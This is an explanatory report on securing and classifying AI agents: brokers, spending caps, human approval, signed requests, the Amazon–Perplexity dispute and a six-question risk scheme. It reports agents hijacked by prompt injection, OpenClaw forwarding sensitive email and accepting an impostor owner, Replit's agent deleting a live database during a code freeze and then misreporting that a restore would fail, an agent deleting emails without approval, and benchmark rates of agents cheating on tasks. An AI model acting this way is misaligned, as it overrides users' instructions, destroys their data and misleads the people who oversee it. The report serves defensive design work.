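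A broker is a separate program that holds the credential and acts for the agent. For example, the agent sends the broker a request to book a particular flight, and the broker checks the request against its rules, adds the credential and contacts the airline. In a comment to NIST, Project Navi proposed a version for coding agents that uses separate containers for the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out approved actions.

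The broker is the only one of the four that keeps the secret entirely from the agent. But a broker that approves every request doesn't protect the account, because a hijacked agent can ask it to buy the stranger's ticket. It needs its own rules, such as a list of permitted passengers. It also needs strong protection, because an agent may attack it. OpenAI's agents took control of the package server that was meant to separate them from the internet.

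| Form of access | What a hijacked travel agent could do | What a thief could still do after the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| User's own session | Spend the miles and the saved card, read past trips, perhaps change the account's email address, and use other logged-in sites | Use a copied session, or take over the account through the new email address |
| Stored key | Anything the key permits, possibly including other travellers' bookings | Use a copied key from any machine until someone replaces it |
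| Delegated token | Make bookings within the token's permissions until it expires | Use a copied token until it expires, unless it requires a key the thief lacks |
| Broker | Request any booking that the broker's rules permit | Nothing, because the agent had no secret to copy |

These methods can work together, and a broker that holds a short-lived token is probably the best arrangement for most companies. Individual users have less choice, because they can't use a delegated token if the airline doesn't issue one. According to NIST, work on standard credentials for consumers' agents is still at an early stage, and it expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy. In the meantime, a user can at least cap the agent's spending by giving it a card number with a low limit, which requires no help from the airline.

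### An upper bound on financial loss

Two things can stop a hijacked agent from spending: it reaches a cap, or someone revokes its access. If C is the cap, r is the most it can spend per minute, and t is the number of minutes until revocation takes effect, its total spending L cannot exceed the smaller of two amounts:

L ≤ min(C, r × t)

Suppose an agent can spend $200 a minute and its operator takes 45 minutes to revoke its access. The agent could spend $9,000 in that time unless a cap limits it to a smaller amount, such as $500.

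| Spending cap | Minutes until revocation | r × t | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| $20,000 | 45 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| $500 | 45 | $9,000 | $500 |
| $500 | 2 | $400 | $400 |

An agent that spends $200 a minute reaches a $500 cap in two and a half minutes. A company would have to revoke the agent's access before then to save any money, and few companies could notice the problem that quickly. For most, a low cap is a much cheaper way to limit losses than a faster security team.

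A spending cap limits losses only if it covers total spending and something outside the agent enforces it. A limit of $700 per ticket does not stop an agent from buying ten tickets at $650 each, for $6,500 in total. A daily cap of $500 allows $2,000 in spending if an agent goes wrong on Friday and nobody notices until Monday. Thirty agents with separate caps of $500 can spend $15,000 between them. This is a realistic danger when they all run on the same model and read the same hostile email.

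Companies also tend to underestimate t, the time it takes to cut off access. This includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and making the revocation effective everywhere. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether the issuer has cancelled it. If an administrator cancels a one-hour token after five minutes, it may keep working on those services for the remaining 55.

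OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026) describes a product from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that lets agents trade on users' accounts. The product has no built-in loss limit, so users have to set their own on a subaccount. Many of those who most need a limit probably won't set one.

A spending cap does not limit harms that involve no payment. A hijacked agent can email a passport scan in a second, and revoking its access a minute later does not retrieve it. The only firm limit on a leak is what the agent could read. If the agent deletes data, the loss is limited to what was added or changed since the most recent backup that it cannot also delete.

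A card limit also wouldn't stop an agent from signing a $1 million contract, such as the renewal in Docusign's scenario, because payment comes later. Nor would it stop much of the harm to third parties, such as the sales an airline loses when the travel agent lets reservations lapse.

### Replit's deleted database

A well-known failure of an agent with live access involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-industry community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the applications the agent builds. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though he had told it to make no changes during a code freeze. The agent then said that restoring the earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data that way.

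The agent's credential allowed it to change the live database, and the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. If the freeze had also switched the agent to read-only access, the deletion command would have failed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by customers.

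A faster response would not have helped, because one command did the damage. Lemkin's loss was small only because an older copy existed. The agent's false statement about the backup could have made the loss much larger, since a less stubborn user might have believed it and started over. After an agent causes damage, its account of what happened is a poor guide to what people can still recover.

### What tests of OpenClaw add

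Personal agents often have broader access than Replit's agent did, because people install them to handle email, files and messages. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, even a sandbox did not stop OpenClaw from messaging strangers through accounts it was allowed to use.

*Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, chat access and a command line. One agent refused to give a researcher a social security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for it. Another accepted a researcher as its owner because the researcher had changed their display name to the owner's.

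These two failures need different remedies. Software outside the model could have caught the impostor by checking a permanent account number instead of a display name. The forwarded email is harder to prevent, because an email assistant needs permission to forward messages and a delegated token would have allowed this one. The operator could limit who the agent can forward messages to, or block its access to messages with sensitive data, but either would make the assistant less useful.

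These experiments suggest that an attacker may not need to hide an instruction on a web page, because sometimes asking the agent directly is enough. They don't measure how often OpenClaw fails in ordinary use, since the owners were cooperating and the researchers were trying to cause trouble.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, and one of the exchange's AI tools played a part. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job and sent a coding test that contained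 malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals, and emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. By 3 November, investigators and partner companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

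People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered in the Binance hack. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames employees who built software by instructing an AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. Segal attributes the rest to familiar methods that didn't require a model, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

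Segal's account fits the known sequence of events better. The attackers had compromised two engineers' computers before the AI tool first appears in that sequence, and the final theft used stolen credentials. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, described a compromised laptop and a service that accepted unauthorised withdrawals, but did not mention AI.

How much the tool contributed depends on what it could access. If it could access colleagues' systems that the compromised engineer couldn't, it was a confused deputy and gave the attackers access they would otherwise have had to find elsewhere. If it had only the engineer's own access, it may have done little more than save them time. Neither Constantin nor The Jerusalem Post describes the tool's permissions or how the attackers got it to work for them. In either case, a company should list its internal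 AI tools among the possible routes to its most valuable systems. Segal calls this the first large incident in which people have publicly asked what hackers can do with a victim's AI.

The theft also shows the limits of hiding a secret behind a broker. In its first statement, Binance said it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because they could get the signing service to use them. A separate system that limited the total amount or new destination addresses might have stopped most of the withdrawals. The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The losses averaged more than $26 million a minute, so even a ten-minute response would have been very expensive without a cap.

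Some of the remedies are easy to adopt. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, which would isolate a malicious coding test even if the engineer suspected nothing. Companies should also promise not to punish employees who report that they ran something dangerous while looking for another job. Otherwise, an employee with a compromised laptop has a good reason to keep quiet.

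### What human approval catches

Human approval works best when a person can see everything that matters about an action before it happens. If the travel agent shows its user the passenger's name, the dates and the price, the user will probably notice a ticket in a stranger's name or a fare of $4,000. The approval request also lets the user reconsider an action that is hard to reverse, such as buying a non-refundable fare.

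Asking the user for approval at the payment page doesn't prevent harm the agent has already done. A hijacked agent may already have sent the user's passport scan to a thief. If the model writes the approval request, the agent can also mislead the user about the purchase by describing a stranger's ticket as the user's own. The software that carries out the payment should therefore write the request, using the same details it will send to the airline. The request will still be wrong if a dishonest reseller supplied false details.

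An instruction to ask for approval is also much weaker than a control that requires it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait. Yue believed the agent lost this instruction when her large inbox forced it to condense its earlier input. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. If the mail service had required her confirmation for every deletion, the agent could not have deleted emails without her approval, even after losing the instruction.

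The main objection to requiring human approval is that people stop reading the requests. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which an attacker sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. An attacker got into Uber's systems in 2022 after a contractor accepted such a prompt. The comparison is reasonable, but NIST gives no measurements of consent fatigue with agents.

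Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve about 93% of its permission requests, which could mean that they approve without reading or that most requests are harmless. It also reports that experienced users skip manual approval more often than newer ones but interrupt the agent more, so some may have stopped approving each step and started watching the whole task more closely. These figures don't show how often people approve harmful requests, which is what a security team most needs to know.

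Even so, users will probably tire of reviewing requests. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. If the agent asks only once a day, for the purchase alone, the user is much more likely to notice a problem.

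It therefore makes sense to require approval for only a few important actions and let software enforce limits on the rest. NIST mentions AI companies' work on "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of actions in advance. This reduces interruptions, but the plan has to be narrow. If the user approves only "book a trip to Lisbon", the agent decides almost everything else. If the plan also specifies one passenger, two dates and a $700 budget, software can check the booking against those details.

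Attackers can also exploit requests for human input. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that a tool could ask for a password this way, which would give the agent the user's full access again. Under the protocol's guidance, tools should not use these requests to collect sensitive information. Users could make it a rule never to type a password into a box an agent shows them.

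### Where NIST's agent identity project stands

NIST has a project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do, but as of November 2026 it had not produced a practical guide. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations with commercial products, started the project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project is separate from the January request for information on agent security and from the planned control overlays.

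The paper came out on 5 February, and NIST (2026) accepted comments until 2 April on how existing identity standards could apply to agents, including how to record their actions and limit the effects of prompt injection. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk on 10 November, and still refers to the demonstration as planned.

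NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback continuously, without deadlines. It is still deciding the project's scope and whether a demonstration is the best way to address the problem. On 27 October, it followed the August post with the second in the series, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

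In the August post, NIST argues that most of the problems are decades old and that companies can already use OAuth 2.0 and similar standards to give agents their own short-lived, limited credentials. This is good advice, and companies have little reason to wait for the final guide before following it. But several readers replied that identity is only part of the problem. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argued that a system should also confirm, before each consequential action, that the agent is authorized to take it. The hijacked travel agent supports this objection, since it would pass any identity check.

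The project may also leave out many of the agents that websites deal with. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the concept paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project concentrates on agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It could help an employer manage its own AI travel agent, but would offer much less to an airline deciding whether to accept a booking from a stranger's agent.

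## How should a website classify the agents that visit it?

A website should classify a visiting agent by who operates it, if the agent can prove that, and by what it is trying to do on the site. The older division of visitors into humans, good bots and bad bots fails when an agent works inside a person's browser.

### Why three kinds of visitor are no longer enough

The old division between helpful and harmful bots worked because each bot had one owner and usually one job. For example, a search engine's crawler indexed pages, and a thief's script tested stolen card numbers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, vets helpful bots through its verified bots programme. But agents also take directions from individual users, as Lee explained in *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare post from August 2025. The same AI travel agent might compare fares for one customer and hold dozens of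 seats for another, so an airline can't decide how to treat a visit from the product's reputation alone.

Blocking all automated traffic instead of classifying it would be drastic. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites figures that attribute to bots about 35% of traffic to Wikimedia's sites and over 50% of the traffic Cloudflare sees. Some of those bots bring sites their readers and customers.

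The human category has a similar problem. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Smith's US appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the browser, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's browser communicates with the shop, so the shop sees one login on one device. The person may take over from the agent between clicks, so a correct label can be out of date within seconds.

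### What the usual signals miss

Every browser sends a short text called the user-agent string, which names the software. Anyone can put a false name in it, and honest agents sometimes have a reason to. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. According to the technical blog Educated Guesswork, one of Amazon's complaints about Comet is that it presents itself as Chrome.

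A site can also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that bots may fetch. Amazon used this file to exclude two of OpenAI's bots, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that it is not legally binding and bots can ignore it. The file also doesn't help the site's owner identify who is visiting.

Behaviour is harder to fake. Rescorla and Barnes mention large numbers of requests, very short gaps between them and attempts to copy a whole site. These signs catch crawlers, but an AI agent that opens 30 pages to book one flight may look like a person who is still deciding. A more sensitive detector will also block people who click quickly or use form-filling software.

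Human-verification tests, such as picture puzzles, are meant to check that a person is present. A user with an agent in their browser can pass the test and then hand control to the agent. Many sites use a score instead of a puzzle. Sample code from the vendor Edge admits visitors who score at least 40 as humans, directs verified agents to a separate interface and blocks everyone else, including any person who scores below 40, as automation that refused to identify itself.

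Network addresses are also unreliable identifiers. Many unrelated customers of a cloud company may share its addresses, and addresses can change hands. Meunier and Major add that an operator who buys its own addresses pays a lot for them and may inherit a bad reputation from previous users. An agent on someone's laptop uses that person's home connection, so its traffic appears to come from an ordinary household.

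Combining these signals helps against crude bots, but much less against an agent like Comet's, because the device, address and login all belong to a real customer.

### How signed requests work

A cryptographic signature lets an agent prove who operates it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. In the design that Meunier and Major propose, a visit by the travel agent to an airline's site would go as follows:

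1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign some facts about the request. These must include the airline's domain name or the full address of the page, the times when the signature starts and stops being valid, and an identifier for the key. The software should also include a random value that it never reuses.
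3. The agent sends the signature with the request, normally along with a web address where the airline can find the public key.
4. The airline, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, obtains the public key and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired. It can also check that nobody has used the random value before.
5. The airline classes the signature as verified, invalid or unverified, and decides what to allow. "Unverified" covers cases such as a public key that the airline could not fetch, and Meunier and Major recommend treating it as one signal among others.

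An impostor can copy the operator's name but cannot forge its signatures without the operator's private key. Signatures also save the operator from having to agree a separate password with each of the thousands of websites an agent may visit.

The minimum signature does not tie the operator to a particular page or purchase if it covers only the domain name and the technical details. Someone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same airline until it expired, unless the airline checked the random value. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and encrypted connections make copying difficult. An airline that wants evidence of who requested a booking should still ask for a signature that covers the booking's details.

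The design is also easiest to use when an agent runs on its operator's servers. An operator cannot safely put its private key in software on users' laptops, because someone would extract it. The operator could instead sign requests on its own servers, which is probably feasible for Comet because the Assistant already depends on Perplexity's servers for instructions.

### Signed agents and the state of the standard

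Cloudflare uses these signatures to define a new class of visitor called "signed agents", which follow the directions of end users, whereas verified bots work for a company. Plushcap's *The age of agents*, a summary of Lee's post, lists ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as early members. Website owners who use Cloudflare can set different rules for the two classes.

The standard is late. The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the technical specifications were due for final review in April 2026 and the operational advice in August. By early September, the page listed no documents for these deadlines. Meunier and Major's proposal, written at Cloudflare and Google, is a working draft that expires on 28 December 2026 unless someone updates or replaces it.

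Several companies already use the protocol. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Vercel, Shopify and Visa had implemented it by October 2025. The guide *Verify an AI Agent*, last reviewed in August 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI also use it in production. Edge calls adoption "early and uneven", citing Google, which signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from its main search crawler. A site that blocked every unsigned bot today would therefore disappear from Google's search results.

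### A valid signature from a hijacked agent

A hijacked travel agent passes a signature check because its software still signs requests as usual, and it would pass any other identity check too. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) likewise says that verification doesn't establish intent, since a verified agent can still do something the site doesn't want.

The working group's charter excludes a vocabulary for bots' intents, reputation systems, the identity of the end user, and ways to detect bots that choose not to sign. A request may carry several signatures, for example from an agent and from the remote browser it uses, but Meunier and Major stress that these show only who signed what. Showing that someone authorised a purchase is left to delegated credentials.

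All users of the same agent also share the same signature. If one copy starts making false reservations, the airline can't single it out by signature alone. The airline has to block the account behind that copy, if there is one, or turn away all of the operator's customers.

Signatures are still useful because they give the airline somebody to contact and a record that is hard to dispute. Some organisations that agents broke into in 2026 noticed nothing, but with a developer's signature in their logs, they could at least have found out later whose agent it was. But an agent that intends to hide will not sign, so a site still needs rules that work when it has misclassified a visitor.

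An airline could do this with the rules below. They depend mainly on what the agent is trying to do, and a verified identity changes them only where it reduces the risk.

| What the visitor does | Main risk to the airline and its customers | Rule for every visitor | What a verified operator changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads fares | Too much traffic | A limit on requests | A higher limit |
| Holds seats without paying | Seats that nobody else can buy | A limit on holds per account | A second limit across all of the operator's users |
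| Buys a ticket | The account holder did not want it | Confirmation on the account holder's phone, showing the passenger and price | Nothing, because the agent may be hijacked |
| Changes the account's email address | Someone takes over the account | Confirmation through the old address and the phone | Nothing, for the same reason |

The confirmation request has to reach the customer somewhere the agent cannot act, since an agent in the browser could click a button on the same page. The request will annoy some people who do not use agents, but an airline could reduce the annoyance by asking only when a ticket is expensive or the passenger is new to the account.

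### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over undeclared agents concerns Perplexity's Comet browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not access Amazon's online store, and it repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would show when a customer had activated Comet's AI assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

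A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site in March 2026, but the order never took full effect. On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled it. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the panel's ruling in place on 10 September.

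Amazon argues that businesses that buy from a shop on customers' behalf should do so openly and accept the shop's decision about whether to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Amazon also objected to Perplexity sending sensitive data to its own servers without disclosing that an agent was shopping.

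According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. In court, the company compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without becoming a separate visitor.

Both comparisons are imperfect. A delivery app usually has its own dealings with the restaurant, whereas the Assistant works through the customer's account. Safari fills in a form but, unlike the Assistant, doesn't choose which kettle to buy.

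The court sided with Perplexity on a narrow point. The hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and Smith concluded that the user did so, with the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions but did not enter Amazon's systems. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using the Assistant. Amazon's evidence of security risks was weak, since only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

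The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws or on different facts, so it does not establish that agents may hide what they are. Amazon can also still regulate access through its terms of service, and it has taken up that option. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

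Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without its cooperation, so websites can detect at least some undeclared agents. But detection costs money. In the Perplexity case, Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to find and block Comet, which a smaller shop could not do.

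### Objections to compulsory identification

Meunier and Major accept that signing an agent's requests reduces anonymity and lets sites associate those requests with a particular agent. To protect privacy, they say a key must never belong to a specific human, only to a company, a role or a product. Cloudflare likewise says the method does not identify individual users. This protects users well when an agent has a million customers, but less well when someone runs a personal agent such as OpenClaw under their own domain name, because the operator and the user are then the same person.

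Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials instead. An organisation that they call an anchor checks an operator against a published policy and issues an endorsement. The agent can then prove to a website that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing whose it is. The site can still limit how many requests each agent makes, but it cannot link one visit to the next through the credential.

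However, this design prevents a site from putting a particular bot on a deny list or auditing what it did. Some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords, also become harder to detect, and an operator could collect many credentials if registration is cheap. Rescorla and Barnes say their design has not yet had significant security analysis. It seems best suited to reading public pages, where a site mostly needs to control traffic, and less useful for tasks such as buying a ticket, where the agent has to reveal the passenger's name anyway.

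One objection to identification is that a shop can use it to shut out rivals. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla also supported Perplexity's appeal.

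Amazon replies that undeclared agents impose costs on it because it must filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers (EMARKETER, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). That is a reason for agents to identify themselves, but it does not justify blocking those that do. A law could require identification and restrict blocking, for example by stopping a dominant shop from refusing rivals' agents while it admits its own. Without such protection, an agent that identifies itself to Amazon is likely to lose access, so its developer has little reason to identify it.

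The companies that check signatures raise a similar concern. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signing each request but objects that Cloudflare's version lets Cloudflare decide which agents count as legitimate. Cloudflare's answer is a registry format that lets anyone publish a list of agents' keys, and the design allows websites to check signatures themselves. The working group's charter also calls for care to avoid bottlenecks. These measures keep the technology open, but many site owners will probably accept their provider's default list, and a small developer missing from it would have to persuade site owners one at a time.

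## How would one agent be put into a category in practice?

A security team can put an agent into a category by answering six questions about it, then separately judging the harm it could do to its owner and to outsiders. The questions combine the schemes of OWASP, AWS, Meta and others with lessons from the 2026 incidents. No standards body publishes these questions as a set, and nobody has tested how well the answers predict harm.

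### Six questions to ask

1. Whose text does it read? The team lists everything that can put words in front of the model, including emails, tool results and other agents' notes, and marks the sources that strangers can write to.
2. What can it contact? The list includes every address the network permits, and whatever those services can contact in turn.
3. What does it hold? Besides data, money and credentials, this covers saved memory and any accounts left logged in on the same machine.
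4. What can it change, and can anyone undo the change?
5. How capable is the model, and how reliably does it follow rules?
6. Who watches the agent, and how fast can they stop it?

For the fourth question, AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* places an agent in scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific change. The team should also ask who could reverse each change and how long that would take. For example, the travel agent's owner can cancel a refundable ticket in minutes, but nobody can retrieve a passport scan once the agent has emailed it to a stranger.

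Most reported failures do little lasting damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A model rated about 41% of them as harmless, 38% as recoverable losses, 17% as costly to repair, and 3.4% (121 reports) as irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and they don't show how often agents fail, because people rarely post about tasks that went well. But they do suggest that a team should concentrate on the few actions that nobody can reverse.

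Instructions alone are a poor safeguard for those actions. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Five Eyes guidance, mentions an agent that deleted a company's production data while trying to fix a problem, even though its instructions prohibited irreversible commands.

To answer the sixth question, the team needs to measure how long revocation takes to work. It can revoke the travel agent's token on a quiet afternoon and record when the airline stops accepting it. The team should also check that the logs record both what the model had read and what the agent did.

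Some evidence suggests that ordinary monitoring works when companies use it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these cases. But an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

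### How often models break rules

Most classification schemes leave out the model's behaviour, which outsiders have found hard to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a new source of data on behaviour. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks (reward hacking).

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

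The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across the scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

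The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a team can check the ones closest to its own use.

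Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the test harder for outsiders to check. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model's cheating rate may not show how easily it can be hijacked. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, although the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. An AI travel agent that reads strangers' reviews needs a model that resists instructions planted in them. If the airlines it is allowed to book may be sold out, it also needs a model that accepts failure rather than cheating. A team should therefore record both how often a model cheats and how often it is hijacked.

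It should also record the model's capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. AISI measured cheating in hacking tests, counting any action that was outside the permitted scope or explicitly against the rules. Its automated monitor may miss cases, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

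These rates are useful mainly for deciding which safeguards to trust, since none of them predicts how often a particular company's travel agent will cheat. The team can list every limit that exists only as an instruction, such as a rule to use approved airlines, and answer the other questions again as if those limits did not exist. For a model that cheats in half of its test runs, the second set of answers is the safer basis for a category. With Astra, a company might reasonably rely on an instruction when a mistake would be cheap to reverse.

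### From six answers to two categories

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, system reach and the ways data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, whatever its average score. In one of the paper's examples, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but belongs in the highest tier because it handles regulated data.

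This rule makes sense because a low risk in one area often does not reduce a high risk in another. Being able to cancel a booking does not help a traveller whose passport details have leaked. The scores still depend on judgement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their illustration, an agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 for its authority to act, although their rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. The purchasing agent ends up in the middle tier, below a general tool-using agent. Another assessor could easily put both agents in the highest tier.

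None of the twelve dimensions covers how capable the model is or how often it breaks rules. A single tier also hides who would suffer the harm. It is better to keep the worst-answer rule but apply it twice, once for the owner and once for third parties, with three levels:

- Low: any likely harm is small.
- Medium: the harm could be costly, but something outside the model limits it.
- High: the harm could be serious, and nothing outside the model reliably limits it.

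### Four versions of the travel agent

Suppose a company runs its AI travel agent on the same model in four set-ups. The sealed test uses dummy data in a closed sandbox. The open test also uses dummy data but has unrestricted internet access. The reader has no credentials and looks up live fares for a real traveller, who then buys the ticket. The buyer has the traveller's airline account and saved card, and it can book without asking. It is instructed to spend less than $700, but nothing enforces that limit.

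| Question | Sealed test | Open test | Reader | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text does it read? | Stored pages that the company has checked | Any web page | Any web page | Airline pages, including advertisements and partners' offers |
| What can it contact? | Nothing | Everything online | Any website, but only to fetch pages | Three airlines and a payment company |
| What does it hold? | An invented passenger and a test card | An invented passenger and a test card | The traveller's cities, dates and budget | Passport details, 80,000 miles and a saved card |
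| What can it change? | Only a virtual machine that the company later deletes | Reservations, forms and posts on strangers' sites | Almost nothing directly | Bookings, miles and account settings, some of them permanently |
| How might the model behave? | It may treat everything as fake, and be right | It may treat real websites as fake | It has little reason to think the task is a test | It has little reason to think the task is a test |
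| Who watches? | Developers read the logs the next day | Developers read the logs the next day | The traveller checks each suggestion | The company can revoke access within 45 minutes |
| Risk to the owner | Low, ranked fourth | Low, ranked third | Medium, ranked second | High, ranked first |
| Risk to third parties | Low, ranked fourth | High, ranked first | Low, ranked third | Medium, ranked second |

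In this table, "owner" means the company and the traveller it serves. The buyer is the most dangerous version for them, because it can spend real money and miles without a firm limit. The reader is next, because it could recommend a bad ticket or reveal when the traveller will be away, but the traveller can check the details before paying. The open test has no real data to lose, although it might download something harmful to the company's machine. The sealed test is the least dangerous, because it puts the least at risk and has almost no way to cause a loss.

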